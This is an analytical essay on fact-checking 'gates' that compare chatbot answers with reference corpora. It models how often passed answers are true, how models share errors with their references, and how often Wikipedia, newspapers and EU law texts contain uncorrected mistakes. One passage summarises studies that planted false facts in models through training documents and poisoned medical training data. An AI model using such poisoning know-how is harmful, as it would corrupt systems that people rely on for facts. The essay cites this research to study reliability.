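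Kwon's own tool looks for lost wording with lists of cue words. The list for negation caught 94% of cases in texts it wasn't built on, while the list for attribution caught about half. English has many more ways to signal that you heard something from someone else than to say "not". When Kwon fed ten pieces of hearsay to mem0, a widely available memory system, it stored eight notes, and the tool flagged five of them. In one of the notes, a rumour about Alice's access had become a promotion with an approximate date, which appeared nowhere in the source.

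How often this happens depends on the material. Lost hedges or attributions accounted for 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from real business emails, where the usual fault was invented information. Kwon was the only labeller and calls the results a pilot, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

A checker can itself lose the attribution when it splits text into separate claims. *CREDENCE* gives the example of a claim that a Facebook post presents 11 photos as pictures of the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method splits this into two claims that put less emphasis on the post. It may well be true that the post says this and false that the photos show the pandemic, so a checker that ignores the post is checking a different claim. AP's rule that the attribution must be in the same sentence as the fact would prevent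 this if the checker didn't then split the sentence.

### Figures that are true of another place or date

In the United States, each state sets its own income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the limit for pregnant women in Massachusetts. It answered 305% of the federal poverty level, but the correct figure is 205%. The current limit in both Missouri and West Virginia is 305%, so official documents do contain that figure for the same benefit and the right year.

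Feng describes correctness as a relation between an answer and a context, which consists of the quantity, the place, the date and the legal definition in use. If any of these changes, a true figure may become false. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025. The figure was Iowa's limit at the time and had been Oklahoma's in 2018, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether the model had the wrong state or the wrong year.

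Of the 981 wrong answers that nine models gave consistently, 58.6% matched another state's current figure. Some of these matches are coincidence, since the figures for 51 jurisdictions fall in a fairly narrow range. But for eight of the nine models, wrong answers matched other states' figures more often than slightly different numbers would have.

Feng tested models, not gates, but gates face a similar danger. Suppose the chatbot answers a question about Massachusetts with "The limit for pregnant women is 305%". If the checker doesn't restore the state and year to the claim before it searches, Missouri's page will fully support the claim. Rashkin and colleagues' rule about standalone sentences is meant to prevent this, but it only helps if the passages in the corpus also include their place and date.

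A corpus often holds only one version of a text, so an answer can match the corpus and still be wrong for the date in question. Feng rescored the released answers of 11 models to questions about amounts in the French tax code on stated dates. In one condition, the models could search a corpus that held only the current version of the code. In that condition, 60% of the wrong answers gave an amount that appears in the current version but not in the version that applied on the stated date. Checking those answers against the same corpus would find each wrong amount in the code.

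## How much agreement with a reference raises the chance that an answer is true

An answer about French tax can match the code in the corpus and still give the wrong amount. Errors like that don't sink the case for gates, because a gate doesn't have to be perfect. It has to make the answers that users see true more often than they would have been without it. The argument that it does has three premises:

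1. The reference is usually right about the questions people ask.
2. When the reference is wrong, the model seldom gives the same wrong answer.
3. The checker can tell whether the answer and the reference agree.

If all three hold, two fairly reliable sources agree on any answer that passes, and they would rarely make the same mistake.

Most objections to gates cast doubt on one of these premises. Some people point out that encyclopedias contain mistakes, so the reference may not usually be right. Others point out that the model learned from the same encyclopedia, so the two may make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker gave definite verdicts on claims that its passages didn't settle, which is a reason to doubt that checkers recognise agreement. Bernstein's telephone call, in which he took a lawyer's silence for a yes, is another. A biased corpus weakens two premises at once,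 since a slanted text is wrong more often and a model trained on similar texts tends to be wrong in the same direction. Two other common complaints are that the corpus doesn't cover most questions and that the gate blocks true answers. Those may be good reasons not to build a gate, but they don't lower the chance that an answer that passes is true.

### What a filter lets through

How true the passed answers are depends on three probabilities, all for questions that the corpus covers. Let r be the chance that the reference is right. Let q be the chance that the model is right when the reference is right, and s the chance that the model gives the reference's own wrong answer when the reference is wrong. Assume for now that every question has one right answer and that the checker never errs. An answer can then pass in only two ways. Either the reference is right and the model agrees with it,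 which has probability rq, or the reference is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − r)s. So

P(true given pass) = rq / (rq + (1 − r)s)

If a model is right 85% of the time, a reference is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, then q is 0.85, the model's ordinary accuracy. The value of s also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If there are 20, all equally likely, as there might be for a date, the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference in a twentieth of the 15% of cases where it is wrong, so s is 0.0075. About 99.95% of the answers that match the reference are then true.

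Now suppose the model learned from the same texts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. Where the texts are right, the model does a little better, so q is 0.87. Where they are wrong, it repeats their mistake 50% of the time, gives the right answer 47% of the time and makes a different mistake 3% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but only 97.1% of the answers that pass are true.

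| Out of 10,000 covered questions | Independent errors | Same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, model right: passes | 8,075 | 8,265 |
| Reference right, model wrong: blocked | 1,425 | 1,235 |
| Reference wrong, model makes the same mistake: shared error, passes | 4 | 250 |
| Reference wrong, model right: false block | 425 | 235 |
| Both wrong in different ways: blocked | 71 | 15 |

Without a gate, 1,500 of these answers would be false. The gate cuts that to 4 if the model's errors are independent of the reference's, or to 250 if the model learned from the same texts and picked up half of the reference's mistakes. It also leaves 1,921 questions unanswered in the first case and 1,485 in the second. True answers that the gate blocks make up 4.25% of all answers in the first case but only 2.35% in the second, because a model that repeats the reference's mistakes has fewer true answers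 that contradict the reference. An operator who judged the gate by complaints about blocked answers would therefore prefer the second case, even though it lets through over sixty times as many false answers.

Expressed as odds, the formula for the chance that a passed answer is true is r/(1 − r) multiplied by q/s. A reference that is right 95% of the time alone gives odds of 19 to 1. If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, agreement multiplies those odds by 113. If the model and the reference rely on the same texts, agreement multiplies them by only 1.74, to 33 to 1, so most of the confidence comes from the reference.

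Agreement adds nothing if the reference is as likely to agree with a false answer as with a true one (q = s). This is roughly what happens when a model checks an answer against its own earlier answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a test in which a frontier model answered each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 50 times. The model's answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

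Agreement is also weaker evidence when a question has fewer possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong model always matches a wrong reference, so s, the chance that a wrong answer matches the reference, is 0.15 even if errors are independent. The share of true answers among those that pass then falls from 99.95% to 99.1%.

### When the checker lets disagreements through

Now suppose the checker wrongly passes 5% of the answers that disagree with the reference. If the model and reference err independently, they disagree on 1,921 of 10,000 questions, so about 96 of these answers get through, of which 75 are false. The reference's own mistakes let through only four false answers. The share of true answers among those that pass falls to about 99.0%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the checker's errors. If the model and reference draw on the same texts, the share falls to about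 96.4%, but the shared errors still outnumber the checker's by four to one. So an operator whose model and reference err independently should spend money on improving the checker, while one whose model learned from the reference needs a different reference.

The 5% also assumes that the checker sees each answer once. A system that tries again after a refusal gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five attempts would pass is 23%. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a question-answering system that put one wrong answer to its evidence check twice. The check refused it once for insufficient evidence, with a score of 77.1, and accepted it the other time, with a score of 100. One version of the system added up the scores from every submission, so the wrong answer's total of 177.1 beat the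 right answer's 100.

Operators can instead make the checker stricter. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a filter set to a 90% target raised the share of fully supported responses from 56–76% to 89–91%, depending on the model and the questions, but kept only 20–60% of the claims. A stricter threshold also does not help with shared errors.

The share of responses counted as fully supported can also make such a filter look better than it is. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna among others, points out that an empty response counts as fully supported by convention. If a filter empties two-thirds of its responses and 90% of all responses count as fully supported, only 70% of the non-empty responses are fully supported.

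### How often models share errors

The value of 0.5 for s was an assumption. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a way to see whether it is a reasonable one. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and asked how often both accept a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

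If one source is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions when their errors are independent and on 5% when the errors overlap completely. Knowing each source's accuracy therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how often both are wrong.

The same formula works for a model and a reference. In the worked example their error rates are 15% and 5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.75% of questions. In the same-texts case both are wrong on 2.65%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between their models' answers, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. So 0.5 is not unreasonably high if models resemble their references about as much as they resemble each other, which nobody in this study measured.

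On three of the researchers' test sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The researchers paired every true claim with a false one, and the models answered without reasoning first, so a working chatbot should do better. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors, because the models' accuracy mattered more.

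The pairing also reveals some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But the pairing doesn't reveal the error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for questions of Colombian law. These results count against the assumption of 20 equally likely wrong answers, because many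 questions have one wrong answer that most of the models choose.

Kim and colleagues then graded other models against one model's answers, which is a filter with a model in place of the reference. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct (the shared errors in the table above). It underrated more accurate models because it marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong (the false blocks in the table).

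### Which errors models pick up from texts

Evidence on how models inherit mistakes from texts is more scattered, but it suggests that they may inherit consistent mistakes more readily than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. A model that reproduced what it had read would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random slips, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct ones 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, no model gave the correct ones more probability than the wrong ones. The result is suggestive at most, because these are tiny models doing arithmetic and algebra, and the correct solutions did get more probability when the wrong ones followed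 one false rule of a different design.

Models are also more likely to believe a false claim that many documents repeat. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts. It believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before they affirmed a false fact, and more if the fact was implausible. The two studies measure belief differently, but under either, a mistake in a single encyclopedia article is unlikely to become an error the model shares.

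Popular myths appear in many articles. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes an early test by Lin and colleagues with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models did worst. Those results no longer describe current models well. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The models affirmed between 8% and 24% of them, while people in earlier surveys believed 51% to 63%. If a reference repeated all 50 myths, s on those questions would be between 0.08 and 0.24, well below the 0.5 in the worked example.

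A model's agreement with a reference can rise sharply if the model reads the reference before it answers. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied a passage arguing for each myth, the share of myths that Gemini 2.5 Flash affirmed rose from 8% to 51%, although Llama 4's share fell from 8% to 4%. Many systems give the model a reference text to write from and then check the answer against that same text. This check can catch misreadings, but it is a poor test of whether the text is right.

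Many of a model's errors don't come from false texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that standard training would produce errors even on error-free text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after that training. A gate that checks answers against a reference works best on errors like these, because the model made them up and the reference is unlikely to contain them.

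*HALoGEN* (2025) looked for the origins of older models' fabrications in large text collections. When the models described meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. But between 38% and 72% of the software package names they invented did appear in the collections, sometimes as the name of a file in a private project, so a checker that only searched for the name would accept those packages.

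A reference from outside the training texts keeps s low. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%. They then checked answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between things such as drugs and diseases, which the misinformation hadn't affected. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though nearly a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

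### Replacing instead of filtering

A gate that replaces the model's answer whenever it disagrees with the reference always gives the user the reference's answer on covered questions. Because the gate doesn't use the model's answer as a second source, accuracy on those questions is r, the accuracy of the reference, whether or not the two sources' errors are independent.

In the worked example, replacing gives 9,500 true answers and 500 false ones, compared with 8,500 and 1,500 with no gate. It gives more true answers than the filter but also at least twice as many false ones, because every reference error reaches the user. If errors are independent, 496 of the 500 are imported, meaning the model would not have made them without the reference. If the model and reference draw on the same texts, 250 are imported and the model would have made the other 250 anyway.

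Replacing helps only if r exceeds the model's accuracy. The net gain equals the gain on questions the model gets wrong minus the loss on questions it gets right, which here is 1,000 in either case (1,425 − 425 or 1,235 − 235). *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) applied this calculation to a 7-billion-parameter model that read retrieved passages before answering. Without passages, the model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. The passages raised its accuracy by 8.0 points on the questions it had got wrong and lowered it by 51.2 points on those it had got right, for a net loss of 3.0 points overall. Even when the passages were certain to contain the answer, the net gain was only 4.2 points. The lost accuracy comes partly from a weak model reading badly, which mechanical substitution would avoid. But commercial gates that rewrite answers also rely on a model to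 read the source.

The rule that accuracy equals r holds only where the reference has an answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages supplied. The model was about six points less accurate with passages than without them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages. When it was given passages but the search had missed the relevant one, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

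### A better model with the same reference

If the reference stays 95% accurate while the model's accuracy rises from 85% to 98%, replacing the model's answers with the reference's now increases the false answers from 200 in 10,000 to 500. The filter still raises the share of released answers that are true, but with independent errors it withholds 490 true answers to stop about 200 false ones. At 85%, it withheld 425 to stop almost 1,500. So as models improve, a larger share of disagreements comes from errors in the reference rather than in the model.

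In test sets, a label is more likely to be wrong when models disagree with it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 11.1% of the images in a standard image-recognition set have wrong labels, but the figure is 61% among images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same effect in sentences where experts had marked the dictionary sense of a word. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disputed 363 of the 4,917 labels, and lexicographers who reviewed those labels changed 211. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors that models share with the key. For "inherent", in a sentence about potentialities inherent in children's souls, two other frontier models chose the same sense as the old label, which all three lexicographers rejected. A filter using that label would have accepted their answers and blocked GPT-5.5's correct one.

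Retrieval experiments also suggest that references help stronger models less. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) gave two models the same 250 questions on fusion research, with and without search tools. With search, Google's Gemma 4 rose from 34.7% to about 49%, while OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4 rose only from 63.2% to about 64%. On biomedical questions, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that larger models with retrieval stayed within one or two points of their unaided accuracy.

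Replacing a model's answers with a reference's whenever they disagree can improve one model's accuracy but reduce its successor's. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version of the SimpleQA questions, and that its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.1%. If the reference were right on 65% of those questions, using its answers would have raised the older model's score by about ten points and lowered the newer one's by about seven.

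People picked these questions to be hard for GPT-4, as Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains, so a reference that is right only 65% of the time is less bad than it sounds. The value of r, like a model's accuracy, depends on what users ask. In *KrishokChat* (2026), the best model without references gave a correct treatment for only 43.6% of Bengali farming questions, so almost any competent farming manual would improve on it. But the same manual might be useless for questions about today's crop prices.

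The value of r in the formula should therefore be the encyclopedia's accuracy on the questions users ask, not its average accuracy across all entries. Suppose an encyclopedia is right about 99% of birthplaces and 75% of current office-holders. If nine-tenths of the questions are about birthplaces, r is about 97%. If the questions divide evenly between the two topics, r is 87%. If a model is 90% accurate on either mixture, replacing its answers with the encyclopedia's would help users who mostly ask about birthplaces and harm users who ask about both topics equally.

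## Errors in references and how seldom they are corrected

The reference error rate is the share of false statements in a reference, on the questions users ask. It equals 1 − r in the formulas above, and the worked example assumed it was 5%. The real rate is hard to measure because measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and anyone with a full list of those would use that list as the reference instead. Researchers have therefore measured easier things, such as how often an encyclopedia contradicts itself or how many mistakes people find in newspaper stories that quote them.

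A reference can be at fault in four ways. First, a statement may be false when written, like the *Post*'s report of what Sloan told the grand jury. Second, it may be out of date. When 22 media organisations tested AI assistants on the news in 2025, one answer given to the German broadcaster DW named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Any news archive contains many articles that support that answer and were correct when published. Third, two passages in the corpus may contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Fourth, a text may mislead by omission even though every sentence in it is true.

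Not all of these faults add to the error rate. An out-of-date statement counts as an error only if the user is asking about the present. A contradiction may mean one false statement or two. Omissions don't count, so a reference with a very low error rate can still mislead people. A gate won't catch omissions, because an incomplete passage supports a claim just as well as a complete one.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

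Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues at Stanford measured contradictions in the English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). They built an AI agent, CLAIRE, that takes one fact from an article, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts, and passes likely ones to a person. They drew 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia saved on November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23. So about 3.3% of facts contradict something else in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Over the whole encyclopedia, that interval would be between 38 and 122 million facts.

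In a typical case, Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the age of his colleague, the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa, as 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as February 1902, which would make him 34. The reviewers were fairly lenient about rounding, and didn't count it as a contradiction when two articles converted the five-cent subway fare of 1904 into 2023 money as $2 and $1.70. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions from prominent articles, 55% were about numbers, and in 23% the two numbers differed by only one, often in a date, where few users would spot the error.

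Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because people reviewed only the facts that CLAIRE flagged, and CLAIRE misses some. On a test set that the team had filled with suspicious facts, CLAIRE's AUROC was 75%. This means that, given a contradicted fact and a consistent one, it would rate the contradicted one as more suspect three times out of four, compared with half the time by guessing.

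At least 3.3% of facts are contradicted, but the share that are false could be smaller, because a true fact counts as contradicted when another article gets it wrong. Costa's correct date of birth counts, for example, because the Niemeyer article conflicts with it. If every contradiction paired one true fact with one false one, only about 1.6% of facts would be false on this evidence, and fewer still if a single wrong sentence conflicted with several right ones. However, the method misses a false statement that appears in one article if nothing else in Wikipedia touches on it. It also misses mistakes that Wikipedia repeats consistently, which are the ones a model is most likely to share. The true error rate could therefore be lower than 3.3% or much higher.

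The team ran the same analysis on two test sets built from Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with another passage. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that are supposed to have one answer each, the figure is 4.0%. One of the FEVEROUS claims concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage could accept either date, depending on which page it found. So people who grade a gate on test sets like these will sometimes mark a defensible verdict as wrong.

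The same paper also reports rates of 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. The appendix describes these as rates of "potentially inconsistent" claims, which suggests that they count CLAIRE's flags before any human review. They can't be shares of confirmed contradictions, because even the lowest is above the overall 3.3%. In the main sample, reviewers rejected 21 of the 44 flags. False alarms are probably more common in history, since CLAIRE is known to mistake disagreements between historians for contradictions. Wikipedia may well be less reliable on history than on mathematics, but these rates don't measure the difference.

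### What people find wrong in stories about them

Researchers have measured errors in newspapers for much longer. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in them, asking what was wrong. He got 591 back, and 46% of those contained at least one error. Other American researchers repeated the study over the following decades and found errors in 41% to 61% of items.

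The 61% comes from the largest of these surveys, which Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published in 2005. Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and separated factual errors, such as a wrong name, date or quotation, from subjective errors, which are passages that a source considers technically correct but misleading. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used the same method on five regional newspapers in each country.

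| | Stories sent | Replies | Stories with a factual error | Stories with a subjective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 47% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 56% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 56% |

With so few replies from Italy, Porlezza and colleagues call those results exploratory. The Swiss papers look clearly worse than the American ones, but that may be partly because Swiss sources were stricter. They rated the errors they found as less serious, 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.8, and they trusted their newspapers more. (The comparison is easy to lose. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, a later review, lists Maier's 61% and the Swiss 60% in the same column, although Maier's figure there counts errors of either kind and the Swiss one counts only factual errors.)

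The American percentages also leave out the third of sources who never replied. Even if none of them had found an error, the share of stories with a factual error would still be 33%, down from 48%.

A gate checks individual claims, so the relevant error rate is per claim rather than per story. Maier later used data from ten newspapers, for which roughly 2,500 sources replied and reported 2,615 factual errors, or about one per story. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts in the average chatbot sentence. If news stories are about as dense, a story of twenty sentences contains 88 facts, and about 1.2% of them are wrong. So half of all stories can contain a mistake even if the reference error rate is well below the 5% in the worked example. The rate would be higher for the details newspapers most often get wrong. American sources reported misquotations in 21% of stories, inaccurate headlines in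 15% and wrong numbers in 13%.

Sources complained most often that a story left out essential information. American sources said this about roughly 28% of stories, and Swiss sources about roughly 35%. Counts of false statements do not include these omissions.

### The survey's own reference

These surveys have the same weakness as a gate, because they compare a text with a reference that they treat as correct. Here the reference is the memory and opinion of someone in the story, who may be wrong or may have disliked the story for other reasons. In 1982 William Tillinghast showed the completed questionnaires to the reporters, and many of them, especially the younger ones, insisted they had been right. He concluded that "much of what is perceived as error is instead a difference of opinion". Misquotation, the most common factual complaint, is also one of the hardest to settle without a recording.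 An earlier study by William Blankenburg found that sources complained less about reporters they knew.

The method also misses errors that came from the source. If a police officer gives a reporter the wrong street, the story will contain the wrong street, and the officer will read it and find nothing to correct. A gate would miss this shared error for the same reason. When Maier's sources explained why mistakes had happened, they blamed wrong information from a source for only about 1% of stories, but a low figure is to be expected when the sources themselves are answering.

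Researchers have suggested checking stories against official records instead. Porlezza and colleagues object that most of what a news story contains has no official record, so this method would replace a doubtful reference with one that covers little of the story. However, a team studying Irish newspapers in 2009 fact-checked 54 items separately from its survey and found errors in 29 of them (54%). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the sources in the other studies weren't just being overcritical when they reported errors.

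Nobody seems to have repeated these surveys recently. The latest one in Porlezza's review is from 2012, and its Swiss and Italian articles date from 2008. Since then, many newsrooms have lost staff and started publishing online first and checking later, which should raise the error rate. Facts have also become much easier to look up, which should lower it. The old figures are the best available, but an operator shouldn't assume they describe a news archive from 2026.

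### How seldom papers correct themselves

Reuters and PBS both make correcting errors a duty, and correcting mistakes promptly would improve a reference however many it made. Maier checked how often ten newspapers did so by following up 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors. The papers had printed corrections for 23 of them, just under 2%. According to the columnist Jack Shafer in Slate, none of the ten had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

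Errors went uncorrected partly because editors didn't know about them. Only about one source in ten told the paper about the mistake. Some of the others thought it was trivial, and some thought reporting it would do no good. The latter may have been right. Maier reports in Nieman Reports that complaints from 130 sources led to four corrections. Some of the other 126 complaints were probably mistaken or too petty to act on, and Shafer notes that most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Still, most American editors and reporters in surveys believed that detected errors are always corrected. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004.

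If hardly any errors are corrected, the number of corrections depends mostly on how hard a paper looks for errors. The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was publishing a toll-free number and an email address for complaints. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) gives the total for 2004 as 3,200. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. More careless reporting is unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold increase in the monthly rate. Shafer argues that the *Times*'s long list of corrections is a sign of rigour, and the NPR case supports his view.

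Suppose a careful newspaper makes 400 errors a year and corrects 40% of them, while a careless one makes 600 and corrects 2%. The careful paper prints 160 corrections and leaves 240 errors uncorrected, while the careless one prints 12 and leaves 588. An operator who built a corpus from the paper with the shorter corrections page would choose the careless one. But a long corrections page doesn't prove that a paper is careful, because one that made 4,000 errors and corrected 4% of them would also print 160 corrections.

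The number of uncorrected errors is unknown, and a newspaper can estimate it only by checking stories that nobody has complained about. Jonathan Stray, in a blog post on accuracy research, proposes that newsrooms check a couple of randomly chosen stories every day. A newsroom that published 1,000 stories a month and checked 60 would know the share with errors to within about 12 percentage points (Stray's own estimate is 10), and the estimate would improve with each month of checks. The operator of a gate could check its reference corpus the same way, with the advantage that it could draw the sample from the passages that users' questions retrieve.

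### Whether the errors lean one way

A newspaper's corrections are useful for learning what kinds of mistakes it makes and whether they lean in one direction. Such a lean matters when checking AI answers against the newspaper because a model trained on similar coverage may share it.

Haslam, Harshman and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, examined 576 corrections to the newspaper's articles about COVID-19. Of these, 245 corrected something about the pandemic itself, such as a number of cases or a vaccine rule. The other 331 corrected details such as misspelled names and wrong locations. Two of the researchers judged whether each original statement had made the situation look better or worse than it was. They classed case counts that were too high and vaccination figures that were too low as overstatements.

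| Effect of the original error | About COVID-19 | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the problem | 134 | 28 |
| Understated it | 58 | 8 |
| Neither | 42 | 294 |
| Unclear | 11 | 1 |

Among the pandemic corrections, overstatements outnumber understatements by more than two to one, far more than chance would produce. Haslam and colleagues conclude that reporters erred towards fear, and stress that pandemic corrections were six times as likely as the others to involve an overstatement. That comparison is much weaker than it sounds, because the other corrections include errors such as misspelled names, which neither overstate nor understate anything. By the same arithmetic, pandemic corrections were ten times as likely to involve an *under*statement. Among corrections that involved either, 70% of those about the pandemic were overstatements, compared with 78% of the rest. The second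 figure rests on just 36 corrections, so the gap means little, but there is no sign here that the paper leaned further towards overstatement on COVID-19 than on other topics.

The lean towards overstatement might come from how errors get corrected and not from the reporting. A correction requires someone to notice the error and an editor to agree. If readers who thought the *Times* alarmist complained more than readers who thought it complacent, overstatements would dominate the record even if reporters made both kinds of error equally often. The two researchers agreed only fairly well about the direction of the errors, with a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Ten of the 346 reporters accounted for 24% of the corrections, so the pattern may partly be the habits of a few people. The study is decent evidence that the errors the *Times* corrected leaned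 towards overstatement. It can't establish how many of the newspaper's statements about COVID-19 were false, because it didn't count the correct statements or the errors that nobody fixed.

The median correction came one day after publication and the slowest after 91 days, but these figures, too, cover only errors that the paper corrected. If most errors never lead to a correction, as in Maier's ten papers, the typical error lasts as long as the article does.

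Just over half of the pandemic corrections concerned a statistic, about the same share as among Wikipedia's contradictions. Errors in numbers may be easier to prove, but an operator deciding which claims to check against more than one text could reasonably start with figures and dates.

### What happens to a correction afterwards

Even when a paper corrects a story, the correction may not reach a gate. According to Newswatch, nearly all the printed corrections in Maier's study also appeared in the papers' electronic archives, though one paper failed to attach a correction to the online version of the story. Some news sites remove a faulty story without explanation, so anyone who saved a copy earlier still has the story and can find no notice about it.

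Articles also change after publication. *NewsEdits* (2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 news outlets, with a median of two updates per article. Many updates just add new developments, but a corpus that saves each article once, soon after it appears, will often contain a version the outlet has since replaced.

A gate that re-saves articles after every change can still miss a correction. Checkers usually split documents into short passages and retrieve the few that best match a claim. If an editor leaves the wrong sentence in place and adds a correction at the foot of the article, the two may end up in different passages. A claim that repeats the error will closely match the wrong sentence, and the checker may never retrieve the correction.

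The best measurements of lost corrections come from outside journalism, where official bodies publish corrections in a standard form that researchers can search for. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for such corrections in public datasets used to train language models. One dataset contains European Union law. The EU issues a notice called a corrigendum when it finds a mistake in a published act, and the corrected text is the one that applies. Of the 2,082 corrected passages where a search could tell the two versions apart, 1,989 (95.5%) still had the mistake in the dataset. Such a high rate is to be expected, because the dataset contains acts as first published and apparently no corrigenda. But a company that built a legal gate from the same files would have the same mistakes.

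Many corrigenda are minor. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves only 20. Some of those are serious: the original French text of a 2002 directive requires certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the corrigendum changes this to two. A gate that checked "one year" against the original would find explicit support in an official source.

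Science has a similar problem with retractions. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. Not all of these papers are false, because journals also retract for plagiarism or duplicate publication. Only about 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results. Still, a gate that treats every paper in such a collection as equally reliable will accept claims that journals have withdrawn.

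Gracia also asked five language models 59 questions about the more serious EU corrections, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the original mistake, 70 matched the corrected text, and the rest matched neither. A gate with only the original texts would have released the 57 false answers and blocked the 70 true ones. The reference is always wrong on these questions, so r is 0 and every answer that passes is false. This is so even though s, the chance that the model makes the same mistake, is about 0.19, much lower than the 0.5 in the worked example.

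Adding the corrigenda to the corpus would not be enough alone. When Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the name of the act made no difference. When each passage came with its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. This test is easy because the label almost gives the answer away, but the result suggests that the models had lacked the information rather than the ability to use it. A corpus that stores only the text of each document leaves that information out.

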